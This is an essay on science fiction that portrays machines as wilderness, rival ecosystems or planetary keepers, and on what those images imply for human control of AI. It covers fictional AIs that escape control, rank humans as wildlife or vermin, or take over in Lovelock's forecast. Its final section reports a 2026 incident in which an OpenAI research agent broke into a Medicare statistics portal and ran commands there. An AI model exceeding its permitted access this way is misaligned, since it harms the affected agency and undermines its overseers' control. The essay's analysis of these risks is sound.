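Chambers makes restraint look easier than it would be with a superintelligence. Mosscap is curious, kind and often puzzled, and the robots show no sign of being far cleverer than people or of wanting anything that people have. A treaty between two such groups is believable. With a superintelligence, the humans would have to ask why it should keep its word, and they might not be able to tell if it stopped doing so. Still, the humans gave up their factories under the agreement, and few fictional societies give up anything like that much for a border.

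### Does the border hold?

A border offers a modest kind of control, since the people behind it only have to keep something on the other side.

| Work | Who draws the border? | Who or what crosses it? | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadside Picnic* | Governments and the United Nations | Stalkers, scientists, stolen objects and the dead | No |
| *To Conquer Chaos* | Nobody. It lies where the damage stops. | Monsters going out, an expedition going in | No, but a repair makes it unnecessary |
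| *The Fractal Prince* | The rulers of Sirr, with Seals and a treaty | Wildcode, jinn and mutalibun | Partly |
| "Neanderthal Planet" | The machines | Anderson | Yes, until the machines leave |
| *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* | Humans and robots together | Dex and Mosscap | Yes, for about two centuries |

Guard posts round the Zone cannot contain its effects, because nobody knows how they spread. Stalkers' children are born with mutations, although nobody has found radiation or any other cause. Redrick's daughter is at first a bright, happy child covered in fine hair, but she gradually loses the ability to speak. The dead climb out of the cemetery inside the Zone and walk slowly home. People who lived through the Visitation and then moved away seem to bring fatal accidents and natural disasters to their new neighbours, so the authorities forbid survivors to leave Harmont.

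The smuggling is easier to understand, and the guards can't stop that either. Richard Noonan, an undercover agent, believes he has nearly ended the trade after years of work, but his boss tells him that more objects are getting out than ever. Burbridge has set up a business that runs weekend picnics for tourists, and the stalkers now use it as cover. The traps inside the Zone stay where they are, but the objects get out because people outside will pay for them and many people in Harmont need the money.

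Sirr has the same weakness. Its merchants grow rich on minds from the desert, and its council votes on whether to let in the enemy that the desert keeps out. On Panga the border holds for two centuries because hardly anyone on either side wants anything from the other. When Dex and the robot Mosscap meet, Mosscap starts the conversation, as the Promise allows. In Macmillan's *The Highway*, the opening chapter of the sequel, Dex reports the meeting to the village councils and to a body called the Wildguard, so the humans evidently still have someone watching their side of the border.

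These five stories suggest that whether a border holds depends at least as much on what the people behind it want as on what lies beyond it. This partly reflects the needs of drama, since a thriller would be dull if nobody wanted to cross the border. But a reader who takes "AI is a wilderness" to mean "build a good fence" has missed that fences in this kind of fiction usually fail because people want to cross them.

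### Who was there before?

The environmental historian William Cronon (1995) has a more basic objection to the image. In *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature*, he argues that wilderness is "quite profoundly a human creation". He means that people decide which land counts as wild, and that their idea of wildness has changed.

Until the late eighteenth century, English speakers mostly used "wilderness" to mean a desolate place that people entered only unwillingly. Romantic writers then found God there, and were often terrified. Cronon quotes Wordsworth's description of an Alpine pass, where the torrents, rocks and clouds "were all like workings of one mind", so people were comparing landscapes to minds long before computers existed. By the end of the nineteenth century, many Americans saw wild land as a kind of Eden and wanted to protect it from people like themselves.

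Fiction about machines uses both meanings of "wilderness". Brunner's Desolation is a waste in the old sense, as its name suggests, and so is the desert around Sirr. The forests of Panga are much closer to a national park. Mosscap, who seems at home in those forests, would be out of place in a wasteland, but a reader can't tell from the word "wilderness" which kind a real machine would resemble.

Cronon's main complaint is about the removal of people. The movement to create American parks came soon after the last Indian wars, in which the government forced the people living in these places onto reservations. Tourists could then enjoy land that looked as if nobody had ever lived there. Cronon writes that the Blackfeet were still accused of poaching in Glacier National Park, on land they had given up by treaty only on condition that they could keep hunting there.

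The Zone has a similar history. People lived in that part of Harmont before the Visitation and buried their families there. Afterwards the authorities closed it off and made it a crime for locals to enter. Stalkers are thieves, and some are worse, but they are also poachers in Cronon's sense, since their own parents are buried on that land.

Calling the setting of Rajaniemi's *The Fractal Prince* a "desert" hides the people in it. Each stored mind there was once a person and could presumably object to being sold, yet the mutalibun treat it as treasure or game. Tori Truslow, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, finds the setting limited for a related reason. Its jinn and flying carpets present clever technology through what Truslow calls "somewhat uncomfortably Orientalist imagery". Rajaniemi borrows this imagery from depictions of somebody else's country, and such depictions have often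 emphasized marvels and made inhabited places look empty.

Like the ocean, a wilderness can obscure who built a machine. The people who built the computer in the Desolation have been dead for five hundred years when the expedition reaches it, so nobody can question them. The builders of real AI may be easier to find, but some people in surveys call AI a jungle, which implies that it grew by itself.

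Cronon thinks the dream of untouched nature helps people avoid responsibility for the places where they live and work. But he wants to keep the idea of wildness, because it reminds people that the world contains things with their own reasons for being. He says a tree planted in a garden is as alien to its owner as one in an ancient forest, and people are responsible for both, "even though we can claim credit for neither". A machine resembles the garden tree, except that its makers can claim some of the credit. They are still responsible for looking after it, even though they may not understand it and it may surprise them every day.

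Cronon's argument doesn't make a dangerous place safe. Hell slime dissolves bone whatever people call the ground it lies on, and guards at the Zone should still keep children out. The argument is relevant to other questions, such as who lived there before, who made the thing and who profits from what is taken out.

Europeans took Manhattan from the Lenape, and in Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet" machines have taken it from humans, who now live on a reserve. The machines don't seem to feel that they have taken anything from anyone. They regard the people as local wildlife that occasionally wanders into town.

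## What does fiction imply when machines evolve as a rival ecosystem?

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out, a Christchurch newspaper printed "Darwin among the Machines", an article by Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. According to a preface in Butler's *Erewhon*, he rewrote and enlarged the article two years later. It grew into "The Book of the Machines", the chapters of *Erewhon* that set out the treatise that led the Erewhonians to destroy their inventions.

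The treatise in *Erewhon* opens by arguing that machines could become conscious later, even though they have little or no consciousness now. The Earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and an observer would have sworn that it could never produce a conscious being, but it did. The treatise adds that machines have changed far more in a few centuries than animals have in the same time.

The treatise answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. It argues that the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and that people are part of the steam engine's. Steam engines don't produce other steam engines directly, but the treatise considers a complicated machine more like a city than an animal, with each part made by another machine that specialises in making it.

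Competition between manufacturers then selects for better machines. Those with poor machines lose business, so people scrap the worse kinds and get rich by working hard to improve the rest. Machines can advance this way without anyone intending it, including the machines themselves. People meanwhile come to depend on them so heavily that, if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. The treatise expects people to live quite comfortably as the machines' domestic animals and doesn't predict a war. It also raises the possibility that humans might end up as "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

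A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, not a rival species. A spade lengthens the forearm, so a person who improves a spade is improving their own body. Butler seems to have taken this reply at least as seriously as the treatise. In his preface, he traces it to a second newspaper article and says the view in that article eventually led to *Life and Habit* (1877), where he set out his own theory.

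The treatise's weak point is its comparison of people who build machines to bees that pollinate clover, because people, unlike bees, can decide to stop. The Erewhonians did stop, but it took a civil war that reportedly killed half the population. At the end of the novel, the narrator, who comes from a country that kept its machines, is raising money to carry Erewhonians off to work for sugar growers in Queensland. This ending rather supports the treatise's point about competition, since any one country can give up its machines but must then live near countries that haven't.

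### Small machines beat clever ones

In Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), machines evolve without human help. The crew of the *Invincible*, a heavily armed starship, land on the barren planet Regis III to find out what happened to their sister ship, the *Condor*. Fish live in the sea, but nothing lives on land. They find the *Condor* with its food stores full, its men dead and tooth marks in the bars of soap. Something had wiped the men's memories so thoroughly that they no longer knew what food was.

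Lauda, one of the ship's scientists, explains the evidence by proposing that a ship from another civilisation landed on Regis III millions of years earlier. He thinks its crew died out, but its machines kept repairing and copying themselves and began to compete for energy and materials. Lem calls this "necroevolution", the evolution of matter that was never alive.

The large, clever machines lost because they needed a lot of energy and many parts and were hard to replace, while tiny ones could live on sunlight and were easy to replace. The survivors were swarms of insect-sized machines and immobile machines that look like metal bushes.

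These "flies" are harmless alone or in small groups. When something disturbs them, they form a cloud that can move fast and climb to the top of the troposphere. A large enough cloud produces a surge of electromagnetic interference that erases the memory of both human and electronic brains.

The swarm needs no high intelligence because each fly only has to join its neighbours when disturbed, and the weapon comes from their number. Over millions of years, flies that did this outlasted machines that didn't. The weapon presumably evolved against other machines, but humans are vulnerable to it too, so the swarm can destroy a species it has never met without knowing that the species exists. The swarm isn't especially bright, and it isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it defeats people whose much greater intelligence doesn't help them much.

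The crew escalate by sending out their best weapon, the Cyclops, an armoured vehicle with an antimatter cannon. It burns large holes in the cloud until the cloud scrambles its electronic brain. The Cyclops then turns back towards the ship, and the crew have to destroy it. By then they understand that they could win only by wrecking the whole planet.

Four men are still missing. Horpach, the commander, and Rohan, the navigator, both know a search is almost certainly useless, but they think somebody should make it, and Rohan goes alone. He carries a device that hides his brain activity. He walks through canyons full of metal bushes and finds some of the men dead. When a cloud gathers over him, he keeps calm, and it leaves him alone. The swarm's inability to reason probably saves his life, because a reasoning mind might have wondered about a man who walked around with no detectable thoughts.

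Rohan comes back convinced that people should leave the planet as it is, and he intends to ask for it to be protected. He finds the swarm fascinating and no longer sees it as an enemy. Jerzy Jarzębski, a Polish critic who wrote an afterword to the novel, thinks humanity's advantage in the story is its ability to stop fighting, not to annihilate an opponent.

Leaving works for the humans on Regis III because the flies never follow anyone into space and the humans have another planet to go to. The native land animals could not leave, and restraint would not have saved them from the machines, which Lauda supposes wiped them out.

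### Parasites in a real computer

Only Lauda claims that simple machines beat clever ones, and nobody in the novel sees the flies evolve. Nearly thirty years later, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which people could watch something similar. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he filled it with short programs that copy themselves.

Ray wrote the first of these programs, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. It finds its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor and does the same. Memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and once it is 80 percent full, a routine that Ray named the reaper deletes programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Tierra also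 occasionally flips a random bit, especially during copying, so some copies differ from their parents.

Ray programmed the ancestor only to copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which his laptop could run in under an hour. In one case he traced the cause to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks its copying routine with a pattern of four instructions, and the flipped bit turned that pattern into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by using a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code.

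Other programs then evolved defences, and still others evolved ways around them. Ray says in a longer account, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, that the whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | It copies itself. |
| Parasite | 45 | It runs a neighbour's copying routine. |
| Immune host | 79 | It copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out beside it. |
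| New parasite | 51 | It can live off the immune host. |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | It copies itself, and makes parasites copy it too. |
| Social program | 61 | It can copy itself only next to similar programs. |
| Cheater | 27 | It sits between social programs and intercepts what they pass to each other. |

When a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which cooperation and then cheating could evolve.

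The smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine, *Messenger*. This gives Lem only limited support, because the result depended on rules Ray had chosen. If every program gets an equal share of processor time, short programs finish copying sooner and outcompete longer ones. In one run where Ray gave longer programs more time, they grew past 23,000 instructions. When he made the rule neutral, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for a long time and then gave way quite suddenly to programs of 400 to 800. Evolution therefore favours small, simple machines only where the disadvantages of size outweigh the benefits, as they do on Lem's planet.

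Tierra also shows how the parts of an ecosystem depend on each other. Ray switched off mutation and ran 20 sizes of host program together, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite. Removing the parasite to protect the hosts might therefore have eliminated about half of the host sizes.

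### The internet as a habitat

Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist with a doctorate in marine biology, mentions Tierra in *Maelstrom* (2001), his novel about an internet that has gone wild. *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* (Watts, 2024) quotes the passage that explains how it happened. Viruses led to filters, filters led to viruses that disguised themselves, and the programmers on both sides got tired of rewriting their code. They built in genes and a source of random variation, and left the rewriting to natural selection. The resulting programs live for a fraction of a second and spend most of it attacking each other. People keep using the network, and nobody is going to "pull the plug over a case of pinworms", because civilisation can't run without it.

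One chapter of *Maelstrom* follows a 94-megabyte program that is looking for empty memory to breed in. It probes carefully, because some predators disguise themselves as empty space. It meets a distant relative, and the two swap pieces of code. Then something sixteen times its size erases the relative and comes after it. The program tries to send the attacker after a false image, but the defence fails because a virus it has just caught from the relative is digging into a vital piece of its code. Nearly everything here has a counterpart in Tierra or in ordinary biology, but Watts adds speed and a sense of crowding.

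Watts also took the programs out of the simulated computer. Ray had run his on one partly for safety, because there they were only data, no more dangerous than a text file. He worried that programs evolving in the code of real computers could be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. But he also thought they might not evolve at all, because real machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. For Tierra he designed a language of only 32 instructions, whose programs could survive mutation. The programmers in Watts's novel overcome this brittleness by deliberately making their code evolvable to save themselves work, so the wildlife still has human makers.

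One near-catastrophe in the book comes from a defence against the wildlife. Engineers train "smart gels", slabs of cultured brain cells, to protect data from the wildlife. As the opening of *Maelstrom* explains, the gels somehow learn a general preference for simple systems over complex ones. The authorities then put one in charge of containing a microbe that could destroy all other life on Earth, and it acts in the microbe's favour. They disconnect it just in time. One of the engineers insists that gels aren't plotting anything and don't even know that the real world exists. He compares them to autopilots, which are dangerous only if somebody connects them to something dangerous, as the authorities had done.

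Later in *Maelstrom*, part of the wildlife joins into a kind of colony that starts to influence events outside the network in the name of Lenie Clarke, the woman who carries the microbe. No human programmed it to do this. Like Lem's flies, the programs achieve together what none could alone. Unlike the flies' cloud, which only reacts when something disturbs it, Watts's colony doesn't need a disturbance to act.

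### Nobody to defeat

When HAL turns on its crew, Bowman can stop the killing by disconnecting its memory. The mechanical flies in *The Invincible* have no leader or central memory to disconnect, so the humans can burn millions of them without getting noticeably closer to ending the conflict. The humans can't negotiate with the flies either, because even if one fly could make a promise, it couldn't bind the others.

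In *Maelstrom*, companies and governments own the machines that the network runs on, so they look as if they should be in charge. They could switch the network off, but they need it too much. In *Erewhon*, each engine has an owner who can stop it, but no owner decides how engines in general develop. Only Ray really controls his ecosystem. He sets the mutation rate, the size of the memory and the rule for sharing processor time, and he can turn off the computer.

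The dangers have little in common. Lem's swarm kills by reflex, and one of Watts's gels nearly ends the world because it learned the wrong lesson from a sensible job. The machines in Butler's treatise may never hurt anybody and would keep people well fed, but people would be unable to manage without them.

People have options even when there is no enemy to defeat. Rohan can leave, Ray can keep his programs in a sealed world, and the Erewhonians can smash their machines, though with terrible losses. In Melissa Scott's *Night Sky Mine* (1996), programs have run wild after a disaster on the networks, and an interface shows them to people as plants and animals. Nobody controls the programs, but people make a living by hunting and harvesting them, a trade Scott's heroine is learning.

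### Does killing them breed resistance?

Attacks on an ecosystem of machines can make it stronger through natural selection, but only if something in it makes copies that inherit its features, the copies vary, and the variations affect how many copies survive to make more. People who picture machines as an ecosystem often assume that attacks will have this effect.

Suppose a million wild programs infest a network, and one in ten thousand is immune to the software that removes them. A purge kills 99.9 percent of the vulnerable programs. About 1,000 of those survive, along with all 100 immune ones, so the immune share rises from 0.01 percent to 9 percent. If the survivors breed back up to a million and the owners run the same purge again, 99 percent of the remaining programs will be immune. The software is then almost useless, even though each purge killed more than nine in ten programs.

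Resistance evolves only if the survivors differ from the dead in some way that their copies inherit. A purge that kills everything breeds no resistance, and neither does one whose survivors were merely lucky. In *The Invincible*, the clouds come back after each attack because there are so many flies. The novel doesn't show resistance evolving, although over a few days the two would look much the same to people on the ground.

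Variation is harder to get than the novels suggest. Computers normally copy programs exactly, and Ray pointed out in 1991 that computer viruses could reproduce but not evolve. But setting the mutation rate to zero wasn't enough to stop evolution in Tierra. Parasites copied so inaccurately that they moved pieces of code from one program to another, so Ray also had to require every program to breed true. Too much variation can be fatal. A few of his populations died out, one of them soon after he raised the mutation rate, so a system that evolves isn't necessarily robust.

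Watts was a little disappointed that the wild internet he had imagined hadn't arrived. He suggests that people who write malicious software want to control it, since a program that only copies itself is of little use for stealing credit card numbers. He was more struck by an experiment by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, which began with random strings of 64 bytes and no self-copying program. The researchers repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two. After thousands or millions of these encounters, self-copying programs usually appeared and took over, even without random mutation. No self-copying programs appeared in one of the programming languages they tried.

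People don't always have to write the first program that copies itself, but they still have to provide a place where programs can overwrite each other freely and run without a time limit. Most owners don't set up their computers this way.

The argument about resistance mostly fails if people control which programs get copied. Suppose the owners of the infested network wipe every machine after the first purge and reinstall everything from a clean original. The hundred immune programs then leave no descendants, so the second purge works as well as the first.

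But people also select when they decide what to copy. Butler, who had farmed sheep, must have known this. A ram that fights off the shearers has no advantage if the farmer won't breed from it, so flocks don't evolve to defeat farmers. Farmers compete to sell wool, though, and over the years their flocks change towards whatever buyers pay for, including traits that no farmer would have chosen. The treatise in *Erewhon* makes the same claim about engines. Any Erewhonian could refuse to build a better one, but a neighbour who built it would take the business, so the ban had to apply to everybody.

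## What does fiction imply when machines run the natural world for us?

In some science fiction, machines keep the air breathable and the rivers clean, and people depend on them as sheep depend on farmers. Farmers both shape their flocks and look after them, and a sheep bred for a heavy fleece does badly if nobody shears it. The flies in *The Invincible* don't look after anything, so Rohan can recommend leaving them alone. People who depend on a machine for air can't leave it alone, and they need to know what it is trying to achieve.

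### A meadow with computers in it

Richard Brautigan wrote the poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" in January 1967, while he was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. It became the title poem of a collection that came out that April in 1,500 free copies, according to the Brautigan Archives' *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, later reused the poem's title for an essay.

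Each of the three stanzas begins with "I like to think", followed by an exclamation in brackets and a description of a place. The first is a meadow where mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", like water touching the sky. The second is a forest of pines and electronics, where deer stroll past computers as if the computers were flowers. The third is a "cybernetic ecology", where people, freed from work, rejoin the other mammals while machines watch over them all. Cybernetics, a fashionable science at the time, studies how animals and machines use feedback to regulate themselves, as a thermostat does.

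In Brautigan's meadow, mammals and machines program each other, but by the last stanza the machines watch over the mammals, and he never mentions anybody who watches the machines. The deer are calm, though they presumably don't understand computers, and people are about to join them. "Grace" is an odd word for a service, because in Christian theology it means an unearned favour, which its recipients have no right to keep receiving.

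Critics disagree about whether Brautigan's poem is sincere. Williamson, writing at the University of Washington, reads it as clearly expressing a desire for a peaceful retreat, and The Elysian, an online magazine, traces it to the optimism about technology that preceded the moon landing. *Poetry and Science Fiction* argues instead that the poem is an ecological dystopia whose tone and structure mock the green utopias of the 1960s.

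The evidence for irony is mostly in the parentheses, where the speaker wants all this "right now, please!" and insists that "it has to be!" An enthusiast might talk like that, but so might someone who is losing confidence. People also say "I like to think" about things they can't prove. The evidence against irony is that nothing bad happens in the poem, which is unusual for a dystopia.

A contributor to English 738T (2012), a University of Maryland seminar blog, felt a shiver at the last line and wondered whether it came from the poem or from living in an age of constant electronic tracking. Being watched over by computers probably sounded gentler in 1967, when few people had used one.

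Brautigan's sincerity matters less to the question of control than the critics suggest, because a sincere poet can describe a trap without noticing it. People might have some control over these machines if the mutual programming continues, but nothing in the last stanza indicates that it does. The danger is that the machines' care could end or change. People can still stroll about with the deer, which is pleasant but wouldn't help them much if something went wrong.

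### A planet with its own categories

In Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* (2000), an automatic probe seeds a lifeless, poisonous planet with nanotechnology and AIs called Winds. The Winds spend centuries giving it air, soil, plants and animals, and build empty towns for future settlers. When the settlers arrive, the Winds don't recognise them as masters. They destroy the settlers' advanced technology and that of everyone who lands later, as the novelist Jo Walton explains in Reactor's *The interesting question of thalience* (2009). About a thousand years later, the settlers' descendants live under kings and queens and treat the Winds as gods.

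The Winds are not broken in the ordinary sense. Schroeder explains on his website that the designers wanted settlers to be able to ask the planet for help. The nanotechnology in a rock would identify it as a rock and offer its services: "I am flint, you can build a fire with me." To do this everywhere, the system had to invent its own categories. It classified the settlers as a kind of wildlife and their machines as a threat to the ecosystem, so the Winds removed the machines and kept the people.

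Unlike the computer in Brunner's Desolation, the Winds don't need repair. They still do what their makers asked, and do it well, on a planet that would turn poisonous again without them. But the makers gave them the ability to decide what everything is, and wrongly assumed that the Winds would see them as the makers saw themselves.

The Winds later split into factions. One, called Mediation, is still willing to work with humans, and another, called Thalience, regards them as vermin. The designers gave every Wind an unbreakable order to protect the planet's ecological template, but no such order to protect the people the ecosystem was made for. If a faction found an ecologically safe way to kill every human on Ventus, it could try it.

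Jordan Mason, the hero of *Ventus*, is a young stoneworker with a rare ability to speak to the Winds. In one chapter he asks Mediation for protection while crossing a desert with a young woman named Tamsin. That night a jaguar lies down beside their fire. A bear, two ferrets and a deer follow, then hundreds of other animals. Tamsin weeps because she feels that nature is blessing them. The next day a bear tears out the throat of the gazelle walking next to it, and the other animals, both predators and prey, step around the body and move on. The Winds are controlling the animals, and Tamsin weeps again.

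This is close to Brautigan's forest, with calm deer among the machinery, except that Schroeder has thought about what the bears eat.

Jordan also learns that he could raise storms or reverse the winter with a single command, and he doesn't much like it. He thinks of the Winds as tyrants, but they keep Ventus a garden, and he isn't sure that human beings would. He is even less sure about Armiger, an agent of a defeated AI, who has come to take over the Winds. Putting people back in charge of Ventus might be a disaster for everything else alive there, though most stories about runaway machines assume that doing so would solve the problem.

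Almost nobody can control the Winds, and Jordan can command some of them only because Mediation sees him as a link to its original programming. The Winds are dangerous because of how they classify people, and people cannot change this by behaving well. Ordinary Ventusians can stay alive by keeping their technology simple. They could do far more if they could talk to the planet, and Jordan is horrified to realise that people have starved there for centuries surrounded by things that might have helped them.

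### What thalience means

The hostile faction is named after thalience, a word Schroeder invented. He describes it as what you get when you find or make things that are clearly objects but behave in ways supposedly possible only for subjects. (A subject has a point of view, and an object is what somebody else looks at or uses.) According to a manifesto in the novel, the aim is to let nature speak for itself rather than as a mouthpiece for human beings. Even a very clever AI isn't thalient if it only gives its makers' ideas back to them.

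Schroeder gave a more practical version in an interview with FactorDaily, an Indian technology site. A self-flying aircraft embodies a theory of aerodynamics that works when no human is around. If machines also developed their own physical theories, those might predict events as well as ours do without using the concepts of particles or energy, and people could then choose between theirs and ours by taste.

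The idea of a mind that has made up its own concepts is attractive to a scientist but worrying to a settler, because such a mind may not be able to explain itself in terms anyone else understands. On Ventus, the Winds and the humans can barely communicate. The writer Will Sargent, whom Schroeder quotes in *My first novel*, points out that a person there can pick up a grain of sand and talk to it but has no hope of talking to the desert.

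Schroeder doesn't regard *Ventus* as a cautionary tale, and he told FactorDaily that the fear of a rampaging AI reflects "a pretty immature view of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is always about something, and only that something can be an ally or a threat. Some of his stories contain AIs that believe they are a river, a forest or a pod of whales. One, The Mighty Brick, believes it is a particular brick lying on a floor. It may be as intelligent as a god, but it only wants to go on being that brick, and Schroeder asks whether such an AI is a threat.

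An AI that believes it is a forest would be a serious threat to anyone who wants to clear a field. In Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, the Winds, the AIs that run the planet, only want it to stay as it is, and the settlers lost their civilisation as a result. Schroeder is right that a powerful mind needn't want to conquer anything, but a mind devoted to preserving a place can still do great harm to the people who have to live there.

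### Robot animals with a job

In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla, the player learns the backstory from old recordings. In the 2060s, a company loses control of its war robots, which build copies of themselves and can burn living things as fuel. Breaking their codes would take decades, but the robots will consume the biosphere in little more than a year. The engineer Elisabet Sobeck therefore leads the design of GAIA, an AI that will do its work after everyone is gone. GAIA eventually shuts the robots down, cleans the air and water, and brings back plants, some animals and finally humans.

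The game takes place about a thousand years later. The new humans live in tribes and know nothing of this history, because the head of the robot company deleted the archive meant to teach them. They hunt machines that look like deer, horses, crocodiles and dinosaurs. The machines graze and travel in herds, and many of them maintain the soil, air and water. The hunters see them as wildlife that carries useful parts.

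Sobeck's team expected that GAIA might make mistakes, so they gave it a subordinate program called HADES to wipe out a failed biosphere and let GAIA start again. About twenty years before the main story, a signal from an unknown source turns GAIA's subordinate programs into independent minds, and HADES starts trying to wipe out a healthy world. GAIA destroys itself to stop HADES, but this works only for a while. Another of the programs, which builds the machines, starts building more dangerous ones because people keep hunting them.

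HADES, the machine meant to correct GAIA, has become the greatest danger in the story. It is hard to blame Sobeck, who had to leave the correcting to a machine because no human would be alive to do it. The only human control that survives is an override device, which the heroine, Aloy, uses against HADES. She can reach it only because she is a genetic copy of Sobeck and the old doors open for her. Everyone else can hunt and fight but can't repair the system that keeps them alive, and in the 2022 sequel the biosphere is failing without GAIA.

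Many more people have seen this picture in *Horizon Zero Dawn* than have read *Ventus*. Sony had sold over 20 million copies of the game by 28 November 2021, not counting those it gave away, according to TheSixthAxis' *Horizon Zero Dawn has officially sold more than 20 million copies* (2022). D'Angelo (2025), in *Horizon Series Tops 40 Million Units Sold*, gives 40 million for the whole series, which must count many fans more than once. Schroeder was pleased that people downloaded the free edition of *Ventus* from his site 1,300 times in July 2008.

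The sales figure is a better measure of how widely the image of machine animals has spread than of how many people have thought about GAIA. The game is long, and Aloy learns what the machines are for only in its later parts, so a player who gives up early may not know that the robot dinosaurs were doing anything useful.

### The same picture as a forecast

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, predicted a version of this arrangement. The hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth, including its temperature. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, Lovelock predicts that electronic beings far more intelligent than people will soon become the dominant form of life. He calls them cyborgs and thinks they may see humans roughly as humans see plants.

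He expects them to be friendly to the planet out of self-interest. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and according to the Gaia hypothesis, organic life keeps the Earth cool. An overheated planet would be bad for electronic beings too, so they would want to keep organic life going, including people, perhaps as pets. People might even be happier that way.

In Lovelock's argument, the cyborgs need forests and algae to cool the planet, but it is not obvious why they would keep humans, who are warming it. They might not always need the forests either, since such clever beings could presumably build giant orbital mirrors like those of the Winds in *Ventus*. The critic Steven Poole, reviewing Lovelock's book for the *Guardian*, enjoyed its "infectious, almost absurdist optimism" but thought that an AI takeover might still give "reasonable cause for alarm".

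Unlike a novelist, Lovelock needed a scenario that was likely as well as possible. He doesn't expect people to control the cyborgs, and he relies on the cyborgs' needs to keep people safe. If he has misjudged those needs, people could be in danger. His readers can do little about this except hope to be treated well as pets or decide not to build the cyborgs. The book is about what evolution will do next, and it gives little attention to the option of not building them.

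### Partners, pets and parasites

Biologists have better words for these arrangements than "friendly" and "hostile". Molesworth, Grigore and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphors of symbiosis*, object that business writers use "symbiosis" to mean people and AI working together harmoniously. In biology, the term includes mutualism, in which both species benefit, and parasitism, in which one benefits by harming the other. The relationship is facultative, or optional, if each species can survive alone, and obligate if one of them can't.

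Whether a person has a good relationship with something is a separate question from whether they could live without it, and confusing the two causes trouble. For example, someone can have an excellent relationship with something they need to survive.

Molesworth and colleagues applied the terms to 15 popular films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Ex Machina*. *WALL-E* (2008) is the closest of these to the works in this section. In it, people have left a ruined Earth for a spaceship where machines do everything. An autopilot called AUTO runs the ship under a 700-year-old order from the head of the company that built it. The researchers class the passengers as parasites. The passengers can't live without machines that don't need them, and a strong enough host may decide to get rid of its parasites.

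The researchers' labels are slightly inconsistent. *The Matrix* (1999) is in the same group, although its machines live off the people. The labels also depend on the researchers' own readings of the films, and other viewers might sort them differently. But the two questions work well on stories that the study didn't cover.

| Work | Who benefits? | Can people do without the machines? | Can the machines do without people? |
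|---|---|---|---|
| "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" | Mammals, and perhaps computers | Unclear, but they have given up work | Unclear |
| *Ventus* | Plants and animals. People get a living planet but lose their technology. | No | Yes |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | People and wildlife, until GAIA's programs turn on them | Not for long | Yes |
| *Novacene* | Both, according to Lovelock | Probably not, once the machines manage the climate | Yes, if other living things do the cooling |
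| *WALL-E* | People, in comfort at least | No | Yes |

In the last four works, people need the machines more than the machines need them. Molesworth and colleagues consider mutualism a good outcome for humans if it stays optional, and a risk if it is inescapable. That is sensible, but people already depend on many systems they cannot escape. Millions of Dutch people live below sea level and would be in serious trouble if the pumps stopped. They don't worry much about this, partly because voters elect the water boards that run the pumps and would soon remove a board that chose to let the land flood.

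The danger in these stories is that people depend on a keeper whose aims they can't correct. The Winds benefit people in many ways, and by the Winds' own standards the relationship is probably going very well, since the humans are healthy and no longer damage anything. But the humans can't tell them that this isn't what they wanted, and the problem is harder to recognise than it would be if the keeper hated people.

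The passengers in *WALL-E* depend on their keeper as completely as anyone on Ventus does, and they get a happy ending because AUTO, the ship's autopilot, has a manual switch. The captain struggles to his feet, uses it and takes the ship back to Earth. The passengers then have to grow food, which none of them has ever done, and the captain seems to think pizza is a plant. A switch is of limited use to people who have forgotten how to do the machine's job, and Brautigan's mammals, free of all their labours, would have forgotten too.

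## How well do these images fit the AI systems of 2026, and what do they hide?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics.

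A weakness in the portal let an outsider run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, list other files and leave a small test file. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

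OpenAI took weeks to notice the break-in. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed an address where the public reports security problems. Nobody at the agency dealt with the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### One break-in, four descriptions

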